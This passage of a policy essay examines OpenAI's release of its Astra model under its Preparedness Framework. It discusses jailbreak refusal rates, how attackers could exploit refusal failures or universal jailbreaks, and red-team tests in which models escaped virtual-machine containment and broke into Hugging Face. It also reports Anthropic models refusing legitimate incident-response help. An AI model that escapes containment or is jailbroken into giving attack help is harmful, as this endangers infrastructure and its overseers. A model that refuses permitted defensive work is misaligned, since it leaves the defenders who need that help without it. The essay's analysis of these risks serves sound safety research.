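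On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. According to Forlini, this group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI released the standard version to the public on 3 September and planned to gradually give more defenders access to the advanced abilities.

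OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its suspicion and two days after announcing the finding. It had been strengthening Astra's safeguards for weeks, so the decision was less hasty than the two-day gap suggests. The gap matters more for outside scrutiny, because OpenAI published the system card, with most of the detailed evidence, on the day of release. Independent experts could not challenge that evidence beforehand unless OpenAI had involved them privately.

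### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it followed the framework's halt rule, which applies once a model reaches Critical. In early August the company only suspected that Astra had reached that level. By the time it confirmed this, its stricter controls were in place.

The case against OpenAI is that it slowed development when its framework required it to halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) instead described the framework as requiring the company to "slow down". The rule never halts development if a developer can keep working on a model until the day it confirms the danger and can finish the safeguards by the same day.

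OpenAI also promised in the framework to set a standard for each safeguard. A standard defines in advance what would count as failure, for example by stating how much expert effort the safeguard must withstand. The public account of Astra's safeguards mostly lists measures and test results, and a fuller report remains internal, so outsiders can't check whether the safeguards met standards that OpenAI had set beforehand.

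In practice, OpenAI followed a looser rule than the one it published in 2025, under which work could continue wherever it met the new controls. That may be better than a complete halt, since some of the work was safety research, but OpenAI loosened its published rule the first time following it would have been expensive. No outside body had to approve the decision. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends whether to release a model, the company's top leadership decides, and a committee of its board oversees the process.

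### Whether the threshold has survived

In May 2026, before the Astra decision, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it announced that it needed an approach that would build on and go beyond the framework. It was still using the framework's capability levels on 22 September, when it classed two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High.

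OpenAI's later announcements are mainly about controlling models during development. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program) and new routes to the internet. OpenAI had paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

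The most recent statement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, appeared on 18 November. Its headings follow a model from research to staff use to public release, and none mentions High or Critical. A Japanese news report on the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

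This is not evidence that OpenAI has dropped the Critical threshold, but the threshold now matters less during development. Under the 2025 rule, the strictest controls began only after tests or a forecast had shown that a model was dangerous. If every frontier training run takes place offline, OpenAI no longer has to recognise a dangerous model in time to contain it. The threshold matters more at release, when OpenAI has to decide which abilities to reserve for vetted users.

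### What Astra's safeguards block

OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks written by other AI models. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of those about cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. But half of them came from a model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the improvement was not simply due to Astra having learned to recognise that model's prompts.

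These figures are for the model alone. The public product also uses classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content. Some of them read the model's internal activity and can hold back an answer while another check runs. A specially trained model reviews suspicious conversations and can block the reply. OpenAI found that this reviewer performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, so it had improved far less than the model it was checking.

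OpenAI also measured how much the safeguards hinder defenders, who often need a proof of concept (a working demonstration) to confirm a flaw. By default, Astra completed only 2.4% of the tasks that asked for one, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access. On authorised mock attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching flaws.

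Trusted access leaves some limits in place. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests. Many of those requests presumably fell outside the program's defensive purpose.

The jump from 2.4% to 92% comes from a difference in permissions, since the model is equally skilled in both cases. Controlling who gets a Daybreak Blue account is therefore about as important as filtering what everyone else can do. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals by verifying their identity. Members must turn on stronger account security.

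A lone attacker with no criminal record might pass an identity check honestly. But OpenAI would know their name and keep monitoring what they did, which should deter anyone who hopes to escape punishment. It would be less of a deterrent to the people who worry Bostrom most, those willing to accept great harm to themselves.

### What one determined person could do with the failures

The danger of an 8.5% failure rate depends on how many forbidden answers an attacker needs. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one forbidden answer, though one is rarely enough for an attack.

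Suppose an attack needs 20 forbidden answers and the model fails to refuse 8.5% of the time. The attacker would need about 235 attempts on average. If each attempt carried a 2% chance that OpenAI would permanently ban the attacker, the chance of collecting all 20 answers first would be only about 1%. Detecting repeated attempts can therefore protect against a long attack even when the model sometimes fails to refuse. The 20 answers and the 2% are invented, and the 8.5% doesn't account for the classifiers.

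This calculation is too optimistic if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. The first success would then make the other 19 easy. OpenAI writes that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. A lone attacker needs only one that keeps working until the attack is finished.

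The published tests suggest that finding a working jailbreak is difficult. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, the browser-flaw benchmark. OpenAI's search found new ones that got Astra to help write exploits, and the company then added defences against them. One measured part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. The searchers could also see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which an outsider cannot. Four private security firms also searched and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

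Most individuals could not match that effort, but many people can search at once, and only one of them has to succeed. OpenAI keeps a team on call to block new jailbreaks, so each may not work for long. Blocking them quickly helps most against attacks that take weeks, as most past attacks on industrial equipment did, and less if the attacker needs the model only for a single exploit.

An attacker could also avoid Astra and use a weaker model without effective safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected cyber misuse might be possible with any company's frontier model.

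### The marginal-risk clause

The framework has a clause for this situation. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
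- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a release decision can change only the marginal risk, which is the extra risk a release adds to what already exists. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, blocking the same abilities in Astra would stop few attacks, while honest defenders would still face refusals.

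The main objection to judging a model by the risk it adds is that many small additions can make a large total. Suppose existing models create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and five developers each add 0.2 percentage points. Each developer can say it barely changed the risk, but together they have doubled it. The standard also becomes looser over time, because each developer measures its added risk against a baseline that earlier releases have raised.

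The third condition is meant to prevent such a race to the bottom, but it does little to limit OpenAI when the rival model is open-weight. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so almost any safeguard on a hosted model is more protective. Preventing the race then depends almost entirely on the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

When OpenAI announced Astra's release, it justified the decision by the strength of its safeguards and did not invoke the clause. The clause would have fit poorly because GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at building browser-engine exploits, is not known to match Astra. The argument for invoking the clause will be stronger if an open model catches up, which current estimates of the gap suggest could happen in the first half of 2027.

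OpenAI can also take rivals' models into account without announcing it. Under its framework, the internal safety group is instructed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly that it is lowering its requirements because of a rival, but not that the group judged existing safeguards sufficient because of a rival's release.

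### Governments step in

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare dates the order to 12 June and reports that the models returned on 1 July.

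The order's stated reason, which Woodward and Rogoyski call ostensible, was the cybersecurity risk of making such systems generally available. They add that the order was reportedly prompted by the kind of ability Anthropic had described in Mythos Preview, which had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own.

A rule based on nationality does not address the danger from unilateral actors very well. If Anthropic had been able to comply with the rule as written, an American who wanted to attack a power station would have kept access, while a hospital in an allied country would have lost it. The episode showed that a government can have a hosted model switched off worldwide at short notice.

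Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. If so, the system is unusual because companies have no published standard to meet. Under a formal system, developers would at least know what evidence they need and have a decision they could appeal.

In December the government turned its attention from release to research. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. On 5 December they replied in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They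 announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

There are good arguments for and against this request. Cryptographic standards take a long time to replace, so leaked findings could do unusual damage. But nobody can start replacing a weak standard until someone discovers the weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The agency also has mixed motives, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

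### The case that release was reckless

OpenAI reserved the Critical level for abilities that open a new route to severe harm, then released a model to the public within two days of announcing that it had those abilities. It judged its own safeguards while competing for customers. It also accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist, and it treats its capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. Critics can fairly ask for more than a promise to respond quickly when thousands of people could die.

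The benefit to defenders does little to justify the public release. Defenders get most of the advanced help through trusted access, because the standard version refuses nearly all requests for proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI could have given Astra only to vetted defenders for six months, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and kept most of the defensive gain. Ordinary customers would have gone without a better model for programming, research and office work. That is a real loss, but developers usually weigh cyber risk against the benefit to defenders.

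OpenAI's best reply is that it can monitor a hosted model and tighten its limits at any time, so the release was much easier to correct than an open one. Better programming help may also reduce flaws in new software. Delaying the release would not have removed the danger inside the company, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before OpenAI had offered the main one to anybody. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how developers contain and use their models.

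These replies support releasing Astra eventually more than they support releasing it in the same week as the Critical finding. Waiting a few more weeks would have given independent experts time to examine the evidence, and the delay would have had modest downsides.

### The case against restriction

The Hugging Face intrusion is also the best example of how restricting models can hinder defenders. When the company's staff asked Anthropic's models for help responding to the intrusion, the models refused because the work looked like hacking. According to Forlini, the company had to use an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the test, so the attacking models were less restricted than the ones Hugging Face could use.

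Hugging Face had the expertise to run another model within hours, but a small water utility almost certainly lacks it. Small utilities were also not among Anthropic's launch partners. They benefit when those partners fix widely used software, but only once they install the patches, and much of their equipment may go years unpatched.

Restriction also gives a few organisations power over everyone else's security. Two American companies and one government can now decide which hospitals, banks and countries may use the best defensive tools, and can change those decisions without warning. In June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access and had no remedy under their contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that limiting who can have powerful AI concentrates the market. OpenAI partly agrees. It argues that advanced cyber abilities are unlikely to stay within a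 few American companies for long, and that trusted people across society should have the defensive tools.

For the smallest organisations, this argument is weaker than it looks. A utility that has left a controller on the internet with its default password needs someone to disconnect the controller and change the password, and a model that writes exploits is little help with either task. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions, so they consider dependence on foreign models mainly a future danger.

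The people who lose most today are probably those who have the skill to use an unrestricted model but lack trusted access, such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and the staff of a company under attack. Faster verification would help them without opening the model to everyone, though a victim may not think to apply until an intruder is already in the network. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve in case those guarantees fail. Hugging Face successfully used an open model it had kept in reserve, but attackers can download the same model.
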